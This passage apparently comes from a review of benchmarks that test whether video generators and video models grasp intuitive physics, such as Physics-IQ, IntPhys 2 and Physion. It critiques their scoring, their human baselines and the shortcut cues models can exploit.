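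This fits the idea that generators reproduce familiar outcomes, but a model that is bad at following written descriptions would fail too. Changing a visible property, such as the colour of the tea, would help distinguish the two explanations. A prompt can also make a generator look better than it is by stating the outcome. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt called for it. Milkey and colleagues avoided this by stating the property without the expected result.

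*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3 and Wan 2.2 on scenes chosen for their visible physics. People found at least one physical error in 83.3 per cent of third-person videos and 93.5 per cent of first-person videos. This measure is strict, because a video with one brief error counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. The results show that errors are still common, but they don't rule out that the models have learned some physics.

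The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, without enforcing physical laws. These results are consistent with that conclusion, though people's intuitive physics would not enforce physical laws either.

### Physics-IQ: comparison with filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ from real experiments, such as a domino chain with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed 66 scenarios with three fixed cameras and recorded each one twice. A generator receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or only the frame at the end of those three seconds, and must produce the next five seconds. Most models also receive a caption that doesn't reveal the outcome.

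The score combines four measures. Three of them compare where motion occurs in the real and generated videos, using

overlap = area of motion in both videos / area of motion in either video

The first measure ignores timing, the second compares the videos frame by frame, and the third accounts for how much motion occurs at each place. The fourth is the mean squared difference between pixels. The scale is set so that two recordings of the same experiment score 100.

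To measure visual realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. Accuracy near 50 per cent means the generated videos were hard to spot.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Generated video identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
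| VideoPoet, one frame | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere, one frame | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

More realistic models tended to score lower on physics, but the correlation was not significant (r = −0.46, p = 0.249), and leaving out Sora changes it to about +0.21. Eight models are too few to show that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, but Sora clearly produced convincing pictures while scoring poorly on physics. All eight models are now old, so the table does not show how current generators perform.

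### Can static backgrounds or blur affect the score?

The three overlap measures count only moving areas, so a static background can't raise them. A generator that just repeated the first frame would have no motion to overlap with the real video, but it could still have a low pixel error because most of that frame would match the real background.

Blur can lower pixel error too. Suppose a white ball is equally likely to land in either of two places on a black floor, with white as 1 and black as 0. A sharp guess has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 1 on average. A picture with grey (0.5) in both places shows an outcome that can't happen, but its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the average for a sharp guess.

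Neither effect can change the ranking much. Motamed and colleagues describe the score as a sum in which pixel error counts negatively. Pixel error differs by only 0.02 between VideoPoet and Sora, while the three overlap measures together differ by about 0.26.

Camera movement and cuts matter much more. If real motion covers 5 per cent of the picture and the generated camera pans so that everything appears to move, the overlap can't exceed 0.05, however good the physics is. Sora often inserted cuts despite instructions to keep the camera still. Motamed and colleagues expect that fixing this would raise its score substantially.

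The overlap measures also don't identify what moved. Stable Video Diffusion often generated implausible motion and objects that weren't in the scene, yet it scored about as high as Sora or Pika on overlap when timing was ignored.

Human judgements give the ranking some support. In a small study with 25 comparisons for each pair of models, participants chose VideoPoet over Sora 19 times and Runway over Stable Video Diffusion 22 times. The researchers blurred all the videos slightly to hide differences in resolution. Cuts in Sora's videos may also have influenced participants, so the study doesn't show how well Sora would have done without them.

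### LikePhys: which video does the generator find more likely?

Physics-IQ requires a generator to produce one particular continuation. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the generator finished videos. It compares the generator's noise-estimation error on a possible video with its error on a matched impossible one, treating a smaller error as a proxy for higher likelihood. *YoCausal* later used the same kind of error for reversed videos. The score is the share of pairs in which the impossible video has a smaller or equal error, so lower is better and guessing gives 50 per cent.

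The best of 12 generators, Hunyuan T2V, still had an error rate of 43.6 per cent, and the worst had 60.8 per cent. These averages conceal large differences between scenarios:

| Scenario | Hunyuan T2V | Wan2.1-14B | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging pendulum | 21.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Block sliding down a slope | 25.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Cube hitting a pile of balls | 50.0% | 43.3% | 83.3% |
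| Waving cloth | 77.1% | 34.3% | 81.4% |
| Flowing river | 68.0% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Orbiting shadow | 38.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Average of all 12 scenarios | 43.6% | 43.8% | 49.8% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that the videos in a pair look so alike that any difference in likelihood must come from the broken law. But error rates reach 83 per cent, and a generator that had learned no physics and responded to no other difference between the videos would be wrong only about half the time. Errors that frequent must depend on some other difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events are sometimes visually simpler. For example, cloth that suddenly freezes may be easier to predict than cloth that keeps waving.

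The low error rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Some impossible versions contain a teleporting object or a ball that changes colour, and every scenario includes an impossible version with its frames out of order. A generator could detect many of these from abrupt changes or unusual motion. Error rates for each type of violation would be more informative than the average.

On the small public IntPhys set, Hunyuan's error rate was 30.5 per cent, while the other eight generators tested had error rates between 43.6 and 51.1 per cent. Hunyuan did clearly better than guessing but far worse than V-JEPA, which had an error rate of 2 per cent on the same set. The change in image noise in the original IntPhys videos could have contributed to Hunyuan's result, since these generators work by estimating noise.

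Yuan and colleagues also compared their ranking of the generators with one based on human ratings of the generators' videos. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.44. With 12 generators, the two rankings therefore agree on roughly 48 of 66 pairs. So the likelihood test provides some information about the quality of a generator's output, even if part of its signal comes from low-level cues.

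### Do automatic judges react to broken laws?

For *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of generated videos of 197 actions, such as juggling or throwing a discus. The best generator followed both the prompt and everyday physics in 32.6 per cent of its videos, and in 22 per cent on a harder subset. In the version published in 2026, the best result on the hard subset was 47.7 per cent. These scores measure more than physics, because a physically perfect video fails if it shows the wrong action.

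People's physics ratings barely correlated with how attractive the videos were (0.09) or how much motion they contained (0.002), so the raters weren't simply rewarding attractive videos.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an automatic judge on about 50,000 human annotations. For new prompts, its physics ratings correlated with people's at 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in human ratings. The judge predicted which videos would pass on both counts with 79.1 per cent accuracy, only 3.5 points higher than an earlier judge that identified almost none of the successful videos.

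When Yuan and colleagues used this judge to rank their 12 generators, its ranking had almost no correlation with people's ranking (τ = −0.09). But they describe counting only videos rated 5 out of 5, while Bansal and colleagues also counted those rated 4. The comparison may therefore understate how well the judge agrees with people.

Later evaluators use narrower questions. *PhyGround* (2026) gives its judge two or three specific things to check for each physical law. Milkey and colleagues found that a list of possible errors, such as objects floating or passing through each other, improved eight of ten judges. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the AUC on ordinary scenes rose from 0.55, close to chance, to 0.75.

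A judge that agrees with people may still be responding to the generator's style. Milkey and colleagues tested this with a baseline that gave each video the average human rating for its generator, regardless of content. For videos with hidden properties, this baseline had an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.71 for their full evaluator, which combines ten judges with measurements of motion. Among videos from a single generator, where the baseline is no better than chance, the evaluator still reached 0.67. The evaluator therefore detects some real differences between videos, but part of its overall agreement with people could come from recognizing which generator made them.

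*PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a 2026 benchmark of 600 matched pairs of simulated videos from the AI company Reka, provides more direct evidence of a visual shortcut. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still. Some models also skipped frames. When Reka printed a random number on each frame, Gemini 3.1 Pro could read only 72 per cent of the numbers from the video but all of them from separate images. When the numbers were consecutive, it got them all right from the video too, evidently by inferring the ones it had missed.

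A model gets credit for finding a violation only if it also names the object and the frames involved. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 60.1 per cent, on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. On objects that start moving without a cause, Claude Opus 4.8's score more than doubled when Reka gave it the objects' positions as text. The main weakness there was extracting the motion from the video, rather than judging whether it was possible.

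Judges also miss many errors that people notice. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag 74.4 per cent of outside-view videos with visible errors and 90.1 per cent of first-person ones. The judge in *Ego2Act* (2026) often missed brief violations that the researchers had edited in, so the paper treats its physics scores as optimistic. *Ego2Act* also tested for false alarms by re-encoding 29 real recordings without changing their content, and the judge did not lower its physics score for any of them. Re-encoding is a mild test, though, because the distorted hands and flickering textures of generated video are much more conspicuous than light compression.

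## What do comparisons with people show?

Automatic judges of generated videos take human ratings as their standard. Plausibility benchmarks also use people as a standard, both to show that a test is solvable and to give models a target. Researchers can compare a model with people in three ways:

- Overall accuracy: how many videos does each judge correctly?
- Errors on individual videos: do they fail on the same ones?
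- Graded surprise: do they find the same events more surprising than others?

Equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared strategy. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 videos right. The person's errors might come from wandering attention, and the model's from small objects that barely affect its prediction error. If the errors are unrelated, they will overlap on about four videos. An overlap of 15 would be stronger evidence of a shared strategy, but the videos could also explain it. If the objects in those 15 videos are tiny and dark, a person who tracks objects and a program that detects pixel changes will both miss them.

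### People on IntPhys

Riochet and colleagues recruited 540 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched eight possible examples, then rated 40 randomly selected test videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The instructions said that some videos showed events that could not happen, but not what kind of events. Two people rated each video. These are the error rates, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

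| Property | Change in plain view | Change behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 18% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | 22% | 30% |
| Continuity | 28% | 47% |

According to the paper's text, people were close to chance on continuity when the objects were visible, but its table shows this result for objects hidden behind the screen. The error rate for hidden objects was 39 per cent when they were still and just over 50 per cent when they moved.

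Many of these errors can't come from a lack of physical knowledge. The error rate for object permanence was 13 per cent even when a scene contained a single motionless object in plain view. Adults know that such an object doesn't vanish, so more likely some participants looked away or used the rating scale differently from others. Participants were paid one dollar for the whole task, which took about seven minutes. Since each clip lasted five to seven seconds, they had only a few seconds to decide on each.

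Riochet and colleagues also attribute the errors to limited attention. They suggest that people missed double violations because they compared only the start of a video with its end, but their tables give this little support. When a screen hid the violations, error rates were at most one point higher for videos with two violations than for videos with one. When the violations were in plain view, a second one lowered error rates by three to six points, so people may have gained less from a second hidden violation than they should have.

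### V-JEPA against the crowd workers

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with these participants on the private IntPhys test set. The table shows error rates for single videos, using either maximum or average surprise.

| Property | Change | People | Largest V-JEPA, maximum | Largest V-JEPA, average | Smaller V-JEPA, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Plain view | 18% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 25.5% |
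| Object permanence | Hidden | 30% | 28.1% | 38.9% | 47.8% |
| Shape constancy | Plain view | 22% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 29.9% |
| Shape constancy | Hidden | 30% | 29.7% | 39.3% | 47.8% |
| Continuity | Plain view | 28% | 7.8% | 28.4% | 26.0% |
| Continuity | Hidden | 47% | 43.9% | 31.3% | 49.0% |

When scored by maximum surprise, the largest model clearly outperformed people only on changes in plain view, where detecting an abrupt change is enough. On changes hidden behind a screen, it led by only 0.3 to 3.1 points. When scored by average surprise, the same model did worse than people on permanence and shape, and the smaller model was near chance on all the hidden changes. The match with people therefore depends on using the largest model and scoring it by maximum surprise.

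V-JEPA's lead over people was much larger on pairs. On object permanence tests where the change was hidden, its error using average surprise was 0.56 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for people. But V-JEPA processed both videos in every pair, while most people never saw a matched pair. Each property's test set has 3,600 videos in 900 matched sets of four, so someone who saw 40 random videos would see two from the same set less than once on average. The human figure therefore mostly compares one person's rating of the possible video with another person's rating of the impossible one.

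Garrido and colleagues also report that V-JEPA's performance correlated well with people's for hidden events. This correlation is across types of scene, so it shows that the same types were hard for both, not that they failed on the same videos. For example, both did much worse on hidden continuity than on the other hidden changes. That may be because an object that reappears in the wrong place can still be close to where it should be.

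Riochet and colleagues observed that their original baselines also did worse on the kinds of scene that people found hard, yet those baselines behaved much like detectors of abrupt change. Having trouble with the same scenes as people is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the same strategy.

V-JEPA's result shows that a model trained only on video can do as well on IntPhys as hurried crowd workers, but not that it has reached the limit of human ability. V-JEPA may also have had a cue that people lacked, since the change in image noise in the impossible videos is far too small for a person to notice.

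### Why did people do so much better on IntPhys 2?

On IntPhys 2, people judged 96.4 per cent of the main set correctly and 92.4 per cent of the held-out set, which has only moving cameras and cluttered scenes. The best models scored close to chance. People made no errors on permanence with a fixed camera. They did worst on immutability (whether an object keeps its shape and appearance) with a moving camera, where they judged 90.4 per cent correctly.

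Bordes and colleagues tested people and video-language models quite differently:

| | People | Video-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Ten videos, all physically possible | Written instructions only |
| Memory of other videos | Up to 96 videos, including all four from each scene | None |
| Input | The whole video, about ten seconds | A limited number of frames, between 10 and 120 |
| Answer | Rating from 1 to 4 | Yes or no, or 1 or 0 |
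| Reported score | Majority vote of three people | Best of several runs |

Seeing all four videos from a scene gives people a large advantage. Someone who has watched a ball bounce off a brick and later watches it pass through the same brick can compare the two. After a few scenes, people also know what kinds of violation to expect. Bordes and colleagues could not give the models the same preparation, because they could not take in ten videos at once or learn from earlier ones. Partly to compensate for this, the researchers reported each model's best run.

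Majority voting also raises the human score. If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A score of 96.4 per cent then requires individual accuracy of only about 89 per cent, and a score of 92.4 per cent requires about 83 per cent. But people tend to fail on the same difficult videos, so voting helps less and individual accuracy was probably higher. Either way, voting can't explain the gap between people and models that score near chance. The number of frames doesn't explain it either, since most models did worse when given more frames.

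Voting explains part of the difference between the two human results. A majority vote of three people would reduce an error rate of 18 per cent, as for visible permanence on IntPhys, to about 9 per cent, and a rate of 30 per cent to about 22. These estimates are rough because the IntPhys figures measure how well ratings separate the two groups of videos. Bordes and colleagues attribute people's lower performance on IntPhys to its artificial screens. They may be right, but they also used a professional annotation service and a different procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the screens.

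People thus score lower than V-JEPA on one benchmark and far higher on that benchmark's successor. The human score depends heavily on how researchers collect it, and a model that "reaches human level" has matched the people who were tested, on the task they were given.

### Do they fail on the same videos?

Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed *Physion* for a closer comparison with people. They simulated eight kinds of scene and asked whether a red object would touch a yellow one by the time everything came to rest. They collected responses from 800 people, 100 for each kind of scene, and excluded 112 who failed attention checks. Participants practised on ten videos with feedback. In each of 150 test trials, they saw the first frame for two seconds and the first 1.5 seconds of the video, then predicted the outcome.

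People were right 71 per cent of the time overall, although the figures for the separate scenarios average 75 per cent. The table compares people with two models. DPI receives the true position and shape of every object from the simulator, as a cloud of particles. DeIT receives only the video. It is an image classifier to which the researchers added a network that predicts future features.

| Scenario | People | DPI | DeIT |
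|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Stacks that may fall | 76% | 63% | 69% |
| Two objects that may collide | 81% | 85% | 68% |
| Containers | 77% | 71% | 67% |
| Falling and bouncing | 74% | 76% | 61% |
| Linked objects | 64% | 66% | 59% |
| Rolling and sliding | 88% | 79% | 62% |
| Draped cloth | 68% | 56% | 61% |
| Average | 75% | 71% | 64% |

DPI's average is close to people's, but DPI did much worse than people on stacks and cloth and slightly better on collisions. Its results also varied a lot, with an interval of 48 to 84 per cent for dominoes.

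To compare individual answers, Bear and colleagues used the correlation between a model's output and the average human response to each video, and Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers found that more accurate models also gave more human-like answers. They take this as weak evidence that something like this prediction task has shaped human judgement.

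But κ rises with accuracy even if the errors are unrelated. Physion has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, so two respondents without a bias towards either answer would agree half the time by chance. If both are accurate, however, they will agree more often simply because they are both right:

| Accuracy of both | Agreement if errors are unrelated | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 71% | 59% | 0.18 |
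| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |

A better measure of shared errors would replace chance agreement with the agreement expected from the two accuracies, a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). κ would then be zero in all three rows of the table. Without this correction, part of the link between accuracy and human-like errors comes from how the measure is calculated.

Videos that most people get wrong are more informative, because a more accurate model agrees with people less on them. Physion contains some of these videos, and people often get them wrong because an object is largely hidden or because a tiny shift at the start would reverse the outcome. Bear and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts such videos correctly may be using a shortcut. That is a reasonable suspicion about a model that receives only video, but DPI could predict them correctly because the simulator gives it the positions of objects that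 people can't see.

This extra information is the main reason that models given the physical state came closest to people. They don't have to work out from pixels where objects are, what shape they are or how they are moving. Bear and colleagues conclude that extracting this information is the main obstacle for vision models. The comparison supports this, but the particle models also have perfect knowledge of hidden surfaces, which no vision system could have. No particle model fully reached the human range of agreement. Adding noise might bring the models closer, because they always make the same definite prediction for a scene, whereas people see imprecisely and disagree with one another.

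Grouping particles into objects also seems to matter. DPI links each object's particles to a shared node. Two similar models without such nodes performed at chance on dominoes when trained on all the scenarios.

Adding the predicted future to the features of the opening segment did not improve the vision models' accuracy (p = 0.53). Any success they had came from information already visible at the start, such as how objects were arranged, and not from a useful simulation of what came next. Bear and colleagues leave open whether that information was a shortcut or a description of relevant physical properties. The models date from 2021, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform.

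### Are they surprised to the same degree?

Ratings record how surprising an event seems, which yes-or-no answers don't, but people use rating scales differently. In *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021), 50 people rated videos for surprise on a scale with a midpoint of 50. Their average ratings separated surprising from expected videos well, with an AUC of 0.938. Yet 22.4 per cent of the surprising videos had an average rating below 50, while 6 per cent of the expected videos had one above 50. Some participants said they gave surprising scenes low ratings to leave room for more surprising ones. A rating of 40 can therefore mean mild surprise or none, depending on the person.

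Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, used surprise ratings to evaluate ADEPT, a model that keeps track of objects explicitly. It works as follows:

1. A neural network finds the objects in each frame and reduces them to coarse shapes. Screens become thin blocks, and everything else becomes an ellipsoid.
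2. The model maintains many guesses about where the objects are, including hidden ones, and moves each guess forward with a physics engine that includes some randomness.
3. It compares the guesses with the next frame and gives more weight to those that fit. A small probability of arbitrary changes, such as an object vanishing, lets it recover after a violation.
4. Its surprise at a frame is −log p(frame | earlier frames), and the highest value becomes the score for the video.

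For example, suppose a ball is still behind a screen in nine of ten equally weighted guesses and gone in the tenth. In a simplified calculation, finding the ball there has probability 0.9 and surprise −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Finding no ball has probability 0.1 and surprise of about 2.3. Unlike V-JEPA's prediction error, this score can be interpreted directly in terms of objects.

Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with an encoder-decoder network, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and an LSTM, a network with built-in memory. None of these three represents objects explicitly. All four models learned from ordinary motion without collisions or violations. The table shows how often each was more surprised by the impossible video than by a matched possible one:

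| Impossible event | ADEPT | Encoder-decoder | GAN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears from behind a screen | 77% | 51% | 63% | 47% |
| Object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Screen swings through an object and back | 73% | 53% | 84% | 63% |
| Same, but the video ends after the first swing | 79% | 61% | 81% | 52% |
| Object skips the gap between two screens | 79% | 77% | 76% | 34% |
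| Object crosses the gap, then two objects are revealed | 80% | 82% | 60% | 53% |
| Object passes behind a screen too quickly | 76% | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| Object ends up beyond a solid wall | 68% | 52% | 44% | 44% |

ADEPT was the only model above chance on all eight, but the GAN did at least as well on the two screen events, which are based on the drawbridge experiment. The screen swings further in the impossible versions than in the possible ones, so a model might succeed just by reacting to more movement. ADEPT and the GAN may therefore have reached similar accuracy with very different strategies. Rivera and colleagues also offered the extra movement as an explanation for infants' responses.

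Sixty people rated how surprising 64 videos were on a scale from 0 to 100. Smith and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each person's use of the scale, then calculated how often people rated the impossible video as more surprising. ADEPT's results were close to people's on six of the eight events, but differed substantially on objects appearing from behind a screen and objects ending up beyond a wall.

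ADEPT's overall deviation from people was 0.40, compared with 0.99 to 1.37 for the other models. Smith and colleagues call this a root-mean-square error, but such an error can't exceed 1 when it compares proportions. If they took the root of the summed squares instead, the typical difference would be 0.40 / √8 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, for ADEPT and 35 to 48 points for the others. ADEPT's relative advantage is the same on either scale.

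This is good evidence that coarse object tracking can reproduce the pattern of which kinds of violation people detect easily. It is weaker evidence about graded surprise, because the final comparison uses only how possible and impossible videos rank within each kind of event. A model could match people perfectly on this measure and still assign far more surprise to a vanishing cube than to a blocked one, when people find the two equally surprising.

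ADEPT also makes some errors that a person would not. In one video, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall. The model's surprise score depended on the object's distance from its expected position and did not account for the wall, so the model treated the short displacement as a small error in perceived position.

The model's design draws on research about infants, but its human data come from adults, whose ratings may not reflect the same process as infants' looking times. NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, asked in its published review for a better justification for using adults.

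A closer test of graded surprise would compare how strongly models and people respond to each event, and when and where those responses occur. Xu and Cai point out that averages can mislead in infant research as well as in models. They cite Yeung and colleagues (2016), who found that infants' looking time to particular regions could reveal a response that didn't show up in total looking time. A model's average surprise over a whole video can also differ from its surprise at the violation, so a correlation between V-JEPA's average surprise and human ratings could come from parts of the picture unrelated to the violation.

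## Which redesigned tests set the cue against the physics?

IntPhys 2, released in June 2025, makes an object's motion useless as a cue on its own. For each scene, Bordes and colleagues combined two settings with two trajectories, so that each trajectory is possible once and impossible once. One scene shows a silver ball rolling down a path that either is clear or has a brick on it:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
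|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Impossible | Possible |
| Clear path | Possible | Impossible |

A system that treats any sudden change of course as impossible correctly judges both videos with the clear path but misjudges both videos with the brick. A system that looks only for the brick can't distinguish between the two videos that contain it.

This does not rule out cues that come from the combination. A ball passing through a brick might produce an overlap of shapes that never occurs in ordinary video, and a system could react to that overlap without representing solidity. Bordes and colleagues reduce this risk by using only scenes in which a screen hides part of the event or the camera looks away and then returns to its original view. A moving camera also makes it harder to find a violation by comparing neighbouring frames, because every pixel changes.

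The benchmark has three parts:

| Split | Scenes | Videos | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | Fixed camera, bright objects, three renderings of each video |
| Main | 253 | 1,012 | Fixed and moving cameras, at easy, medium and hard levels |
| Held-out | 86 | 344 | Moving cameras, complex scenes with distracting objects, answers not public |

The three renderings in the debug set look the same to people but differ slightly in their pixels, for example because clouds have drifted. A video-language model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three, and independent guesses would all be right one time in eight. Bordes and colleagues warn that models can be very sensitive to such noise, but in the V-JEPA example they plotted, surprise differed only a little between renderings. The debug set has five scenes, so it can expose a fragile model but can't show that the main set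 is free of artefacts.

### From near-perfect to near chance

All four prediction models in the original study scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, including three that had done well on IntPhys or better than guessing. These are their pairwise accuracies:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
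| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

V-JEPA 2's small lead on the main set may come from the choice of settings, since Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues used the debug videos to choose the settings, a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size scored 53.8 per cent. Guessing would score between 45.7 and 54.3 per cent in 95 of 100 tests of this length. The other video models they tested, including the newer V-JEPA 2.1, also scored within that range.

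Video-language models have improved much more. The best one in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6 per cent. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues cited scores of 77.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. These newer scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization. CAIS tests the models itself, as its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains. The models judged videos one at a time, which is harder than comparing pairs.

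The benchmark is therefore no longer beyond current models, although people still do much better. The crossed design also makes it hard to score 77 per cent from motion or the presence of an obstacle alone. If the dashboard uses the main set, memorized answers could still explain the score, because the answers to that set are public. A score on the held-out set would settle whether they do.

### Why did the scores fall?

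Part of the fall comes from the change in image noise in the original IntPhys. The detector that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built to find it identified the impossible video in 99.8 per cent of pairs. Scores on their corrected version, IntPhys v1.1, make it possible to estimate how much the noise had helped each model:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, size H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
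| V-JEPA 2, size g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, size G | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| JEP-AV, size L | 98.4% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

For four of the five models, correcting the noise accounts for 53 to 62 per cent of the total fall in score. The score of the fifth, the largest V-JEPA 2 model (size g), did not change, so that model had evidently not benefited from the noise. Villar-Corrales and colleagues give no v1.1 score for the first V-JEPA, the model that reached 98 per cent.

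Scores on v1.1 are still well above chance but uneven. V-JEPA 2 at size H scored 83.4 per cent on continuity and 72.2 on permanence, but only 52.6 on shape constancy. V-JEPA's results on hidden changes of shape had been the best evidence that it retains information about objects out of view, and the later model's result weakens that evidence. Another model, AV-CDiT, scored 73.0 per cent on shape, so the corrected videos still contain enough information for a higher score.

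The correction may also have made the test slightly too hard. It replaces every pixel in the impossible video that lies within 3 grey levels of its counterpart in the possible one. This removes the noise, but it could also remove a faint shadow or reflection that is evidence of an object.

Limited memory could explain much of the remaining fall. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with windows of 2.7 seconds (16 frames at 6 frames per second), but the videos last about ten seconds. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that a window this short makes most items impossible to solve. Once the brick is outside the window, the model's input no longer shows whether the ball should have bounced. V-JEPA 2 did best with an eight-second window and had the highest score of the four models, which is consistent with this explanation.

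But a longer memory is not enough. AVJ-WM, which predicts future JEP-AV features, can use up to 64 seconds of earlier video. To check that it does, Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed it eight seconds of a scene, then unrelated footage, then the original scene again. Having seen the scene before lowered its error in predicting four seconds ahead by 8.4 per cent, even after 48 seconds of other footage. It still scored 49.0 per cent on IntPhys 2. However, remembering what a kitchen looks like is easier than remembering one small object behind a screen, so the model may still lack the kind of memory IntPhys 2 requires.

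The richer scenes are a less convincing explanation for the prediction models. V-JEPA 2 scored 54.0 per cent on the easy level and 59.4 on the hard one, and V-JEPA scored 52.0 and 57.4. These differences are small for an easy level with only about 50 pairs, but they don't suggest that plainer scenes help. Gemini 2.5 Flash did score higher on the easy level, as expected, with 64.4 per cent against 54.5 on the hard one.

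Some models may lose track of the object before their handling of physics can be tested. Cosmos can use only nine frames of context, or 1.5 seconds at this test's frame rate. In one example, the ball disappeared from the model's reconstruction of those frames while it was still visible in the video, probably because the ball was small.

The scoring may also miss some successes because of the averaging problem Xu and Cai describe. Attention probes, which don't rely on the surprise score, did much better on IntPhys 2, so the models' features probably contain more information than their surprise scores reflect.

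### Would a child's view help?

Another possible reason for the low scores is that internet video is the wrong material to learn from. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a paper from December 2025, describes a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, the children's head-camera videos. These are the accuracies on IntPhys 2:

| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
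| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

The paper concludes that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggests adding information about movement and actions. These models did not learn to pass the test from a child's view. The choice of training data may still matter, but a benchmark can't be used to rank training sets when every model scores near chance on it. SAYCam also covers only about two hours a week of each child's life.

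The model trained on instructional videos is the most useful comparison, because it had scored more than 70 per cent on every property of the original IntPhys. A change in training data can't explain its drop to 54 per cent. The noise in IntPhys may have helped this model, as it helped several later ones.

### When an earlier event sets the context

Weihs and colleagues introduced InfLevel in 2022. In its gravity test, the correct outcome depends on whether the cup has a bottom, which an earlier clip shows. Each outcome is correct for one kind of cup, so neither the object's path nor the final picture is a reliable cue.

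Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested nine video models on the benchmark's real recordings. On solidity and gravity, the two properties for which the earlier clip matters, all nine scored within the range expected from guessing. On continuity, V-JEPA 2.1 reached 80.6 per cent and the JEP-AV encoders about 78. The largest V-JEPA 2 model scored 45.4 per cent, further below chance than guessing would normally produce, so something other than continuity must have affected its score.

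The failures on gravity and solidity may again come from missing context. Even AVJ-WM, which has a 64-second window, received at most 3.5 seconds of context in this evaluation. InfLevel prevents models from using the final event as a cue, but its results therefore don't separate failures of memory from failures of physical knowledge.

### When the answer depends on something hidden

In X-VoE, the benchmark with the falling cubes, the system has to work out what a wall could be hiding, so comparing object counts isn't enough. Dai and colleagues also built a system that infers the states of hidden objects from video and can redraw the hidden part of the scene. They report that its judgements agreed with human common sense.

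A redrawn scene is more informative than a surprise score because an observer can check whether the hidden objects are in sensible places. But the benchmark uses only a few simulated situations, so a system could learn which arrangements are acceptable in each one, for example that extra cubes are fine if the floor was never visible, without being able to infer hidden causes in other situations.

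Two tasks in IntPhys-X separate counting from following events in order. In Random Walk, two characters hop left or right on a board, and each kind of hop has its own sound. The model then gets only the sounds of further hops and has to choose the correct final positions. Counting each kind of sound is enough, because the order of the hops doesn't matter.

In 3-Cups, a ball is under one of three cups, and each sound stands for swapping two of them. If the ball starts on the left, swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves it to the right. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle, so counting the sounds no longer works.

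| | Random Walk | 3-Cups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| AVJ-WM | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| People | 84.7% | 84.4% |

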